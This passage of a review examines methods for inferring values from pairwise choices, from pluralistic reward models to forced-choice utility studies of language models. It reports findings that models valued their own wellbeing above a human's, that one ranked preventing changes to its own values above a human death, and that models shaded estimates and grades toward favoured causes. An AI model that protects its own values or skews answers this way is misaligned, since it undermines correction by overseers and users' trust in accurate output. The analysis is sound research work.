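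The pooled ranking also depends on which other answers the researchers include. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model trained only on comparisons between A and B ranks A first. With C included, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 70 per cent, so the model ranks B first.

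Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each answer a range of scores. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When the model had no information about which criterion applied, differences between the answers accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone. A wide range shows that something is unaccounted for, which could be a second criterion, a second group of raters or ordinary inconsistency.

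The range can still be useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 20 per cent in one version of the new model and 13 per cent in another.

### Components of the differences between answers

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to extract several dimensions from about 550,000 pooled comparisons. People labelled some of the comparisons and a GPT model labelled others. An existing model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smallest model. For every comparison, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list.

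Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, followed by the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate reward function, which Luo and colleagues call a head. A head scores an answer by multiplying each of the answer's numbers by the corresponding entry of the direction and adding the products.

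The raters' choices have very little effect on the heads. If a rater had picked the other answer, every number in that comparison's difference would change sign. PCA works with products of pairs of these numbers, and a product stays the same when both its numbers change sign. The choices can affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first.

Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 10 units of length and 1 unit of accuracy, and raters always choose the more accurate one, which is the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter in the other half. The differences in (length, accuracy), chosen minus rejected, are then (10, 1) and (−10, 1) in equal numbers. Subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (10, 0) and (−10, 0), so the only component is length, which no rater cares about.

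Luo and colleagues justify their method by deriving an approximate equation for the reward direction that best fits the choices and saying that a component of the differences would satisfy it. They do not work out the equation's constant. It is −1/4, and with a negative constant the only solution is a reward of zero. The heads may still be useful, because most of the tests used lists of numbers from models already trained to predict preferences, and those numbers probably vary most along directions that matter to raters.

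The researchers examined the 100 heads with the most variation. Most of the best-performing ones were among the first 40, and adding heads beyond 100 improved performance little. The number of heads that helped on their benchmarks does not show that people have 100 values.

To interpret the heads, Luo and colleagues measured how well each one predicted choices in labelled categories. In the smaller reward model, head 9 predicted 96 per cent of choices correctly on pairs that tested humour. It was also among the best heads for user-friendliness, at 80 per cent, so "humour" would be an incomplete name for it. Picking the best of many heads also exaggerates accuracy. If 100 heads made random predictions on a category of 80 pairs, the best would be correct on about 64 per cent. This effect cannot explain a score of 96 per cent, but it makes smaller differences between heads hard to interpret.

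To fit a new person, the method measures how badly each head alone predicts a few of that person's choices and gives the head a weight proportional to exp(−loss). A head that predicted every choice correctly and with certainty would get only twice the weight of one that always gave each option a 50 per cent chance, though a confidently wrong head would get almost no weight. The weights therefore filter heads and don't estimate how the person trades one dimension against another.

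| Method, fitted to 5 choices where it adapts | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward, not adapted | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform entries | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian entries | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 heads from PCA | 90.0% | 93.1% |

PCA did best with both models, but with the smaller one random heads achieved up to 72 per cent of the improvement over a single reward. The "new people" in this test were categories of the benchmark, such as humour or scientific rigour. Choices that all follow one stated criterion are probably easier to predict from five examples than those of a real person, who may care about several things.

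### Weights for each rater

The PCA method does not use the raters' identities, so it cannot separate dimensions on which raters disagree from those on which they all agree. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) instead decomposes a table of the raters' choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. If every rater always chose the more accurate answer, all the rows would be the same, and the only component would track accuracy, regardless of the answers' lengths.

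*LoRe*, which gives each rater separate weights, also learns its dimensions from the choices. Its main test with a large and varied group of people used PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. After about four choices from each new participant, *LoRe* reportedly predicted 71 per cent of their other choices, compared with 61 per cent for a single reward pooled across participants. A competing method, which converts a person's choices into a hidden code and feeds it to the reward model, predicted 58 per cent.

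Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the released LoRe code that undermines these results. The code formatted the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could distinguish the two by the brackets alone. With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the original reward model. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed that the fault had affected the published accuracies.

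They then tested their own method, which splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The existing reward model correctly predicted 64 per cent of held-out choices, their method 67 per cent and the corrected LoRe 61 per cent. LoRe had fitted 99.5 per cent of its training choices, which suggests that it had memorised them.

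Setting the personal part to zero for everyone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and limiting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new raters, personal weights fitted to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and those fitted to up to 50 choices were never more accurate than the shared ones. Personal weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

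This could mean that the raters barely differed or that the method couldn't detect the differences. Eldagla and colleagues checked the second possibility with their 60 artificial raters. Each rater's own direction predicted 91 per cent of that rater's choices, while one shared direction predicted 52 per cent. When they planted two opposite preferences in the real PRISM answers, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can find strong differences but may miss weaker ones, especially if the model's numbers represent them poorly. Even with the artificial raters, it matched only about half of the directions it recovered to the right rater.

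### When rater types are identifiable

More raters would not necessarily help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers raters whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Half of them have one set of weights, and the other half have the same weights with every sign reversed. If each rater compares only one pair, each answer wins half the time in every pair, whatever the weights are, so raters with strong opposite preferences can't be distinguished from raters with no preferences.

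The problem remains when one group is larger. Suppose 70 per cent of raters value the formal answer 2 units more than the casual one, and 30 per cent value it 2 units less. The formal answer wins 65 per cent of comparisons, as it would if 40 per cent of raters liked formality that much and 60 per cent did not care. This is because the 30 per cent who prefer the casual answer cancel out 30 of the 70 per cent who prefer the formal one. Comparing answers that differ more or less in formality would not separate the two populations either.

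Offering a third answer does separate them. In the earlier example of two equal groups, we can add a neutral answer. One group values the formal, neutral and casual answers at 1, 0 and −1, and the other at −1, 0 and 1.

| Population | Formal | Neutral | Casual | Formal against neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite groups | 38% | 24% | 38% | 50% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
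| Everyone mildly dislikes the neutral answer | 38% | 24% | 38% | 61% |

Nobody likes the neutral answer best, so the opposite groups rarely choose it from three, but their preferences cancel out when answers are compared in pairs. The last row shows why it helps to ask both kinds of question, or to use a model that links the three answers through a feature such as formality.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that, with unlimited raters, one choice per rater from at least three options determines the whole distribution of weights. This requires that the features vary freely, including by very small amounts, that the answers shown not depend on a rater's weights, and that extreme weights be rare enough.

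They tested this with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice between phrases from a personality test. Their algorithm sorts raters into types, much as earlier methods sorted simulated agents, and trains a language model for each type. Using choices from three options raised accuracy from 52 to 58 per cent for one of the opposite personalities and from 55 to 58 per cent for the other, but lowered it from 65 to 63 per cent for the third. Models trained with the true types reached 71 to 77 per cent, so the algorithm did not recover the types well in practice, even though they are identifiable in principle.

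The theorem also relies on the features. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) shows that without them, some mixtures of types cannot be identified even when researchers can offer any set of options. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. The share of raters who choose each answer from any set is the same in both populations, because C and D can be chosen only when A and B are both missing. Asking each rater to choose between A and B and then between C and D would distinguish the populations, because raters who choose A also choose C in the first population and D in the second.

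*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) similarly finds that several choices from each person can identify more than a single choice can. Recovering a rater's full set of weights from pairs could take thousands of independent contrasts, because modern reward models have thousands of features, but detecting lasting disagreement about one pair takes far less data.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for an even split.

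| Explanation | Same rater, asked twice, agrees | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random each time | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with fixed, opposite tastes | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 100% |

It can be proved that repeated questions measure lasting disagreement between raters, that a "no preference" option measures hidden ties, and that measuring both together requires both methods. The rate at which different raters disagree with each other, minus the rate at which the same rater disagrees with their own earlier choice, is exactly half the lasting disagreement, defined as the variance between raters in average response.

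The proof assumes that repeated choices are independent and that raters without a preference pick either option with equal probability. A rater who remembers the first choice, or who always picks the longer answer when unsure, would appear to have a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data built to satisfy these assumptions.

Asking participants the same questions again would also help to interpret the results on PRISM. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model predicted 64 per cent of the choices of 278 participants it had not been trained on. The 36 per cent it got wrong reflects inconsistent choices, lasting disagreement between participants and the model's mistakes. If participants often reversed their choices when asked again, even perfect personal weights could not predict most of that 36 per cent.

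### Conflicts within one rater

A rater may also hesitate because one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the rater say that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Their theory concerns comparisons of trajectories, but a chatbot's answer can count as a short trajectory.

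Their model uses the difference between the options on each value dimension. The sum of these differences makes a clear preference more likely, and their spread makes "incomparable" more likely. For two dimensions, the scores for the four responses are

S/2, −S/2, a and gC + b,

where S is the sum of the two differences, C is the gap between them divided by √2, and a, b and g are constants. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a = 1, b = 0 and g = 1, two options that are equal on both dimensions get "equally good" 48 per cent of the time and "incomparable" 17 per cent. If one option is 2 units more helpful and 2 units less safe, the figures are 13 and 78 per cent. An ordinary pairwise model would predict an even split in both cases.

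Drago and colleagues assume that the observer knows the number of dimensions and a list of features from which each dimension is a weighted sum. With sufficiently varied comparisons, the observer can then identify the total reward. If there are two dimensions, the observer can also recover each one, but not which is which or the overall size of the conflict between them. Ordinary comparisons reveal less, because they leave the matrix ambiguity unresolved. However, because the model simply adds the dimensions up, their units already include the rater's tradeoff weights.

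With three or more dimensions, infinitely many descriptions fit. Suppose one option is 1 unit better than another on the first dimension and equal on the other two. The differences (1, 0, 0) have the same sum and spread as (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), so the model predicts the same responses. The better option dominates the other under the first description, but under the second it is worse on the third dimension. An observer therefore can't always tell which options are undominated, though the policy that maximizes total reward is the same under both descriptions.

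Drago and colleagues also prove that any model that behaves sensibly with four responses and at least two dimensions has a non-convex loss function. A standard fitting procedure may therefore stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The method depends on raters choosing "incomparable" only when their values conflict. A rater who chooses it because a question is vague, or because judging the answer takes too much effort, would add apparent conflict that is not in their values.

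### Value, style or sampling

Suppose one of these methods finds a component that favours medical answers with warnings. Raters may care about safety, they may like a cautious tone, or the chatbot with the best medical knowledge may happen to add warnings. Any of these explanations would make the component predict choices in the original data, but two further experiments would distinguish between them.

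| Explanation | Answers from other chatbots | Same advice in a less cautious tone |
|---|---|---|
| Raters care about safety | Component still predicts choices | Choices stay the same |
| Raters like a cautious tone | Component still predicts choices | Raters choose the cautious version |
| The best chatbot added warnings | Component stops predicting choices | Choices stay the same |

In the first experiment, the other chatbots must differ in how often they add warnings, but the better chatbots must not add them more often than the worse ones. In the second, the rewritten answer must keep every warning that affects what a patient should do.

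Eldagla and colleagues tested their shared direction by flipping the labels on the pairs and refitting the model. The new direction was unrelated to the old one and predicted choices no better than chance. The original direction therefore reflects what raters chose, unlike a PCA component. But when they fitted the direction to PRISM and applied it to Community Alignment, it did worse than the existing reward model, so part of it probably depends on the particular people, prompts or answers in PRISM.

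The direction was more similar to 7 of 11 named concepts than random directions were. Removing the part it shared with the existing reward model left five concepts: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Most of these sound like style. The similarities were tiny, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.08, so even the closest concept accounts for less than 1 per cent of the direction. Answer length was not the explanation, because word count predicted only 50.8 per cent of choices.

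Even a component that passes both experiments doesn't show whose welfare the raters had in mind. A high-income student may rank the Pell Grant information low because it is of no use to them, and still think that a chatbot for all applicants should include it. If raters are told only to choose the better answer, each has to decide whether that means better for them or better for applicants in general. Asking each rater both questions would separate the two judgements.

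## Forced choices put to language models

Researchers can offer a language model choices and infer from its answers what it seems to value. A model will answer hundreds of thousands of questions, and it has no memory of its earlier answers in a new conversation, so repeating a question is a cleaner test of consistency than it is with people. But most of the outcomes it chooses between are hypothetical, and its answers can depend on details of the question.

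### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

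They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Each time the outcome comes up, its utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the better outcome wins 76 per cent of the time. The curve is close to that of softmax choice, but some outcomes can be noisier than others.

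Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average.

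Lotteries provide a separate check on the utilities inferred from a model's choices. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 2, an agent that maximises expected utility should assign a utility of 1 to a lottery with a 50% chance of each. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility.

### Exchange rates between lives

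To compare bearers, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved in each country and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. Suppose N lives have a utility of 0.5 ln(N) + 1.15 in Japan and 0.5 ln(N) in the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15, the same as about 10 American lives, since 0.5 ln(10) ≈ 1.15. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also found that it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

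These rates are sensitive to small changes in how often the model picks each option. If every variance in the example is 1, the model saves one Japanese person over one American 79 per cent of the time. If that figure fell to 71 per cent, the exchange rate would drop from 10 to 5. When the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are compared. With a slope of 0.4 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth about 18 American lives, but ten Japanese lives are worth about 315, or 31 each.

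The general pattern has reappeared in newer models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more so than Christians.

### Neutral answers and the order of the options

A model that must choose "A" or "B" has no way to rate two lives equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" every time. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that the ranking of countries largely reflects how researchers ask the question.

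The forced-choice format alone is unlikely to explain a rate of ten to one, though. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally and used nationality only to break ties, it would still save five Americans over one Japanese person, and the fitted rate would be close to 1. Training may instead have taught the model to call all nationalities equal when a question makes the comparison obvious. Offering unequal numbers of lives along with a neutral option would help distinguish these explanations. Given the same choice between five Americans and one Japanese person, a model that valued lives equally would save the five, while a model with a real exchange rate of ten would save the one.

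Forced choices also don't show whether the model would skip both options if it could. *do llms have stable preferences*, a post about choices between tasks, adds the option to opt out and sets its rating to zero, so a negative rating means that the model would usually skip the task.

The order of the options also affects the answer. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models simply favoured one letter out of habit.

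A habit of favouring whichever outcome is listed first can hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 unit in log odds, and listing an outcome first adds 3 units to the log odds of choosing it. The model picks x 98 per cent of the time when x comes first and 12 per cent when x comes second. Averaged over both orders, it picks x 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without the habit.

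*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features such as a view. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its choices contained no information about how much it valued any feature. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer as a student, price alone predicted its choices perfectly.

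### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities changed little when they translated the questions into other languages, reworded them or placed them after unrelated software-engineering text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. They asked models the bare question and also had them choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The model could reason at some length within the task before answering.

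One study asked five language models to choose between every pair of 50 outcomes from six domains. It presented each pair in different contexts and in both orders, with ten repeats, giving 122,500 choices per model. The models were two Llama models, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

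The high correlation mostly reflects large differences between domains, such as between saving a life and owing money. Rankings within a domain were less stable. The second column of the table gives the correlation between the two contexts that disagreed most, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much an outcome's utility, relative to that of receiving $1 million, varied across contexts. It is the largest value divided by the smallest.

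| Domain | Lowest correlation | Significant rank differences | Variation relative to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.71 | 24% | 1.84 times |
| Animals | 0.83 | 34% | 1.58 times |
| The model's own survival and values | 0.84 | 22% | 2.17 times |
| Money | 0.86 | 20% | Not applicable |
| Power for AI | 0.92 | 19% | 2.31 times |
| World events | 0.92 | 7% | 2.73 times |

World events had some of the most stable ranks but the least stable ratios. The utility of an extreme outcome such as nuclear war can change a lot without affecting its rank.

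Across all pairs of outcomes, the median variation was a factor of 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues call these ratios exchange rates, but the ratios measure something different from the rates of Mazeika and colleagues. Each ratio is one outcome's utility divided by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. If saving one American has a utility of 2 and saving one Japanese person has a utility of 3.15, the ratio is about 1.6. With the slopes of 0.5 from the earlier example, however, it takes ten American lives to match one Japanese life. The ratios also become very unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The figure of 2.47 therefore doesn't show how much the ten-to-one rate would vary.

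Sampling error must also account for some of the variation, because five estimates would differ even if nothing had changed. A related experiment, in which Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, suggests that sampling error is not the main cause. Changing the task altered the rankings significantly in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of the model's output.

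These changes can reverse conclusions about whose welfare a model puts first. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one human death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. An observer who used only the bare question would have concluded that the model always put the human life first.

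Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. A model choosing an outcome for a Reddit post may pick what the writer of such a post would favour, much as a novelist picks what a character would do. Its choices would then be evidence of what it expects from Reddit users rather than of its own preferences.

### One dominant attribute or several

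Choices between kidney patients show how a model combines several attributes of each option, whereas exchange rates compare goods one at a time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models scenarios from the human studies described earlier. In one experiment, models compared the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. The patients differed in age, drinking and whether they had had skin cancer.

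In the pooled human choices, youth counted for more than light drinking, but people still tended to prefer an old patient with no other disadvantage to a young one who drank often and had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 ranked every young patient above every old one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. Dickerson and colleagues compare this pattern to a strict priority.

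As with safety and speed, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking as a strict priority on youth. With weights of 4 for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health, the worst young patient scores 4 and the best old patient 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the best old patient ranks higher, by 5 to 4, as in the human ranking. The DeepSeek models could be trading off the attributes with a larger weight on age. A better test would compare a healthy 50-year-old with a 49-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer, because a strict priority on youth would still favour the younger patient, while a weighted sum might not.

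The human ranking also pools answers from 289 people, so it may not match any one person's ranking, whereas each model's ranking comes from repeated runs of one system. Each participant compared all 28 pairs of patients, so researchers could check how many people based their choices on a single attribute.

In a separate set of 14 scenarios, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. Models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney". This was true of GPT-4o too, although it always chose the neutral answer about nationality, so offering a neutral option is not enough to make a model express indifference. Nationality may be a special case, if models have learned in training that it should not affect the value of a life.

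Models' priorities were easy to change. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. After training, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 77 per cent of new decisions, up from 58 per cent and about as many as a simple decision tree. It was still poor at predicting when people would choose the coin flip.

### A model of polite speech

The methods described so far give each outcome a score or compare a few listed attributes. With a structured psychological model, researchers instead specify in advance which goals might produce a choice, then estimate the weight of each goal. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of politeness that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020.

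In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model learns that the speaker would give the cake a certain number of stars, from one to five, and picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". If s is the speaker's true opinion, the utility of saying u is

U(u) = ω_inf log P(s|u) + ω_soc E[stars|u] + ω_pre log P(φ|u).

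The first term is high when the listener would infer the true opinion. The second is the number of stars the listener would infer on average, which represents how good the listener would feel. The third rewards the speaker for seeming to have a particular balance φ between honesty and kindness, where 1 means purely informative and 0 means purely kind. The speaker makes a softmax choice based on these utilities.

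Suppose the cake deserves one star, and ignore the third term. The made-up figures below show how the other two weights affect the best reply.

| Reply | Chance that the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Utility with weights (0.8, 0.2) | With (0.5, 0.5) | With (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.4 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
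| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | 2.92 |

Only the balanced speaker, who tries to be both informative and kind, chooses the vague reply. People with both goals also used more indirect replies when the work was bad.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. φ was about 0.23 higher with a small amount of reasoning than with none, which means the systems projected more concern for information. Telling the systems to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted their weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals shifted people's weights. When told to make someone feel good, the systems put more weight on appearing kind and less on conveying the truth. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern could help diagnose sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of accuracy.

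The weights for people and language models are in different units, because the human study used a scale from zero to three hearts and the language models used one to five stars. If the two scales cover the same range of feelings, one heart equals about 1.33 stars, so the same concern for the listener gives a smaller weight per star than per heart. The direction of a shift is therefore easier to compare than its size.

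The fit is also weak evidence for the three goals themselves. The inferred weights predicted held-out data better than weights drawn at random, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06, but a model with different goals might fit just as well. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better.

### From stated choices to actions

If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, the model should work harder for outcomes that it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking. A panel of other language models then compared the submissions without being shown which outcome was the prize.

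| First version against second version | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect was small. The appeal for effort improved the models' work, which shows that they had room to improve. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than no prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices do not show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

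Models might also have ignored the prizes because they did not believe in the sponsor. Their weaker work for harmful causes suggests they did not ignore the sponsor entirely, though training to avoid harmful requests could have weakened that work whatever they believed.

A model's preferences have more influence when its answer directly selects the outcome. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to rate leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, to pick randomly between two of them for a user. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to pick the activity they had rated higher. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were also biased when they reasoned little, but not at their maximum reasoning setting.

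In another test, a user wanted an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, or below it in other versions. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that helped the cause. This is weaker evidence that stated choices predict actions, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the shift itself.

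Similar effects appeared in agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse in one of two data sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences can therefore affect effort in some tasks, even though the competition prizes did not.

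*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models' preferences among entities such as organisations predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the weights in models' social and environmental preferences from a range of economic choice tasks with payoffs, because no single task can reveal them all. It then examines whether these weights are consistent with those inferred from strategic games. If the two sets of weights differed, one-off choices would be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a negotiation.

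### What a good fit implies

Coherence rules out random answers but does not show that a ranking has anything to do with values. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet, for example, would never produce a cycle, and a Thurstone model would predict nearly all its choices. The stability under translation that Mazeika and colleagues found rules out alphabetical order and suggests that the models respond to what the descriptions mean. But the models could still be ranking outcomes by how favourably people usually write about them.

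Evidence from inside a model faces a similar difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that such a predictor might only detect that a task is about mathematics, a subject the model prefers. The post proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A predictor that only detects the subject should then fail, while one that tracks the model's evaluation should still predict its preferences.

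A model that makes coherent choices may also still give inconsistent dollar amounts. If it judges that a person would pay $50 more for A than for B, and $30 more for B than for C, it should judge that the person would pay $80 more for A than for C. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility measured in dollars can reproduce models' average judgements of this kind, and reports that the judgements are inconsistent.

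A good fit also doesn't reveal the value dimensions. The Thurstone model fits a separate mean for each outcome and doesn't identify what the outcomes have in common. One dimension is always enough to represent a single ranking, as it is for one driver's total reward. Utilities from several contexts could reveal more if the contexts changed the weights on a shared set of values, just as different drivers had different weights.

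The exchange rates also don't show why a model favours people from one country over people from another. The model may treat a country's name as evidence of how poor or how young a person is, and favour whoever seems to need help most or to have longest to live. It would then value people in both countries equally but hold different beliefs about them. If so, the gap between the countries should shrink when the question gives both people the same age, income and health.

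In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this problem by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its choice. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of being ill at 20 per cent and recommends treatment. If it minimises expected loss, it must weight a missed illness at least four times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment. If the probability behind its choice were actually 50 per cent, the same recommendation would show only that it weights a missed illness at least as heavily as an unnecessary treatment. The inferred tradeoff is therefore only as reliable as the model's report of its beliefs.
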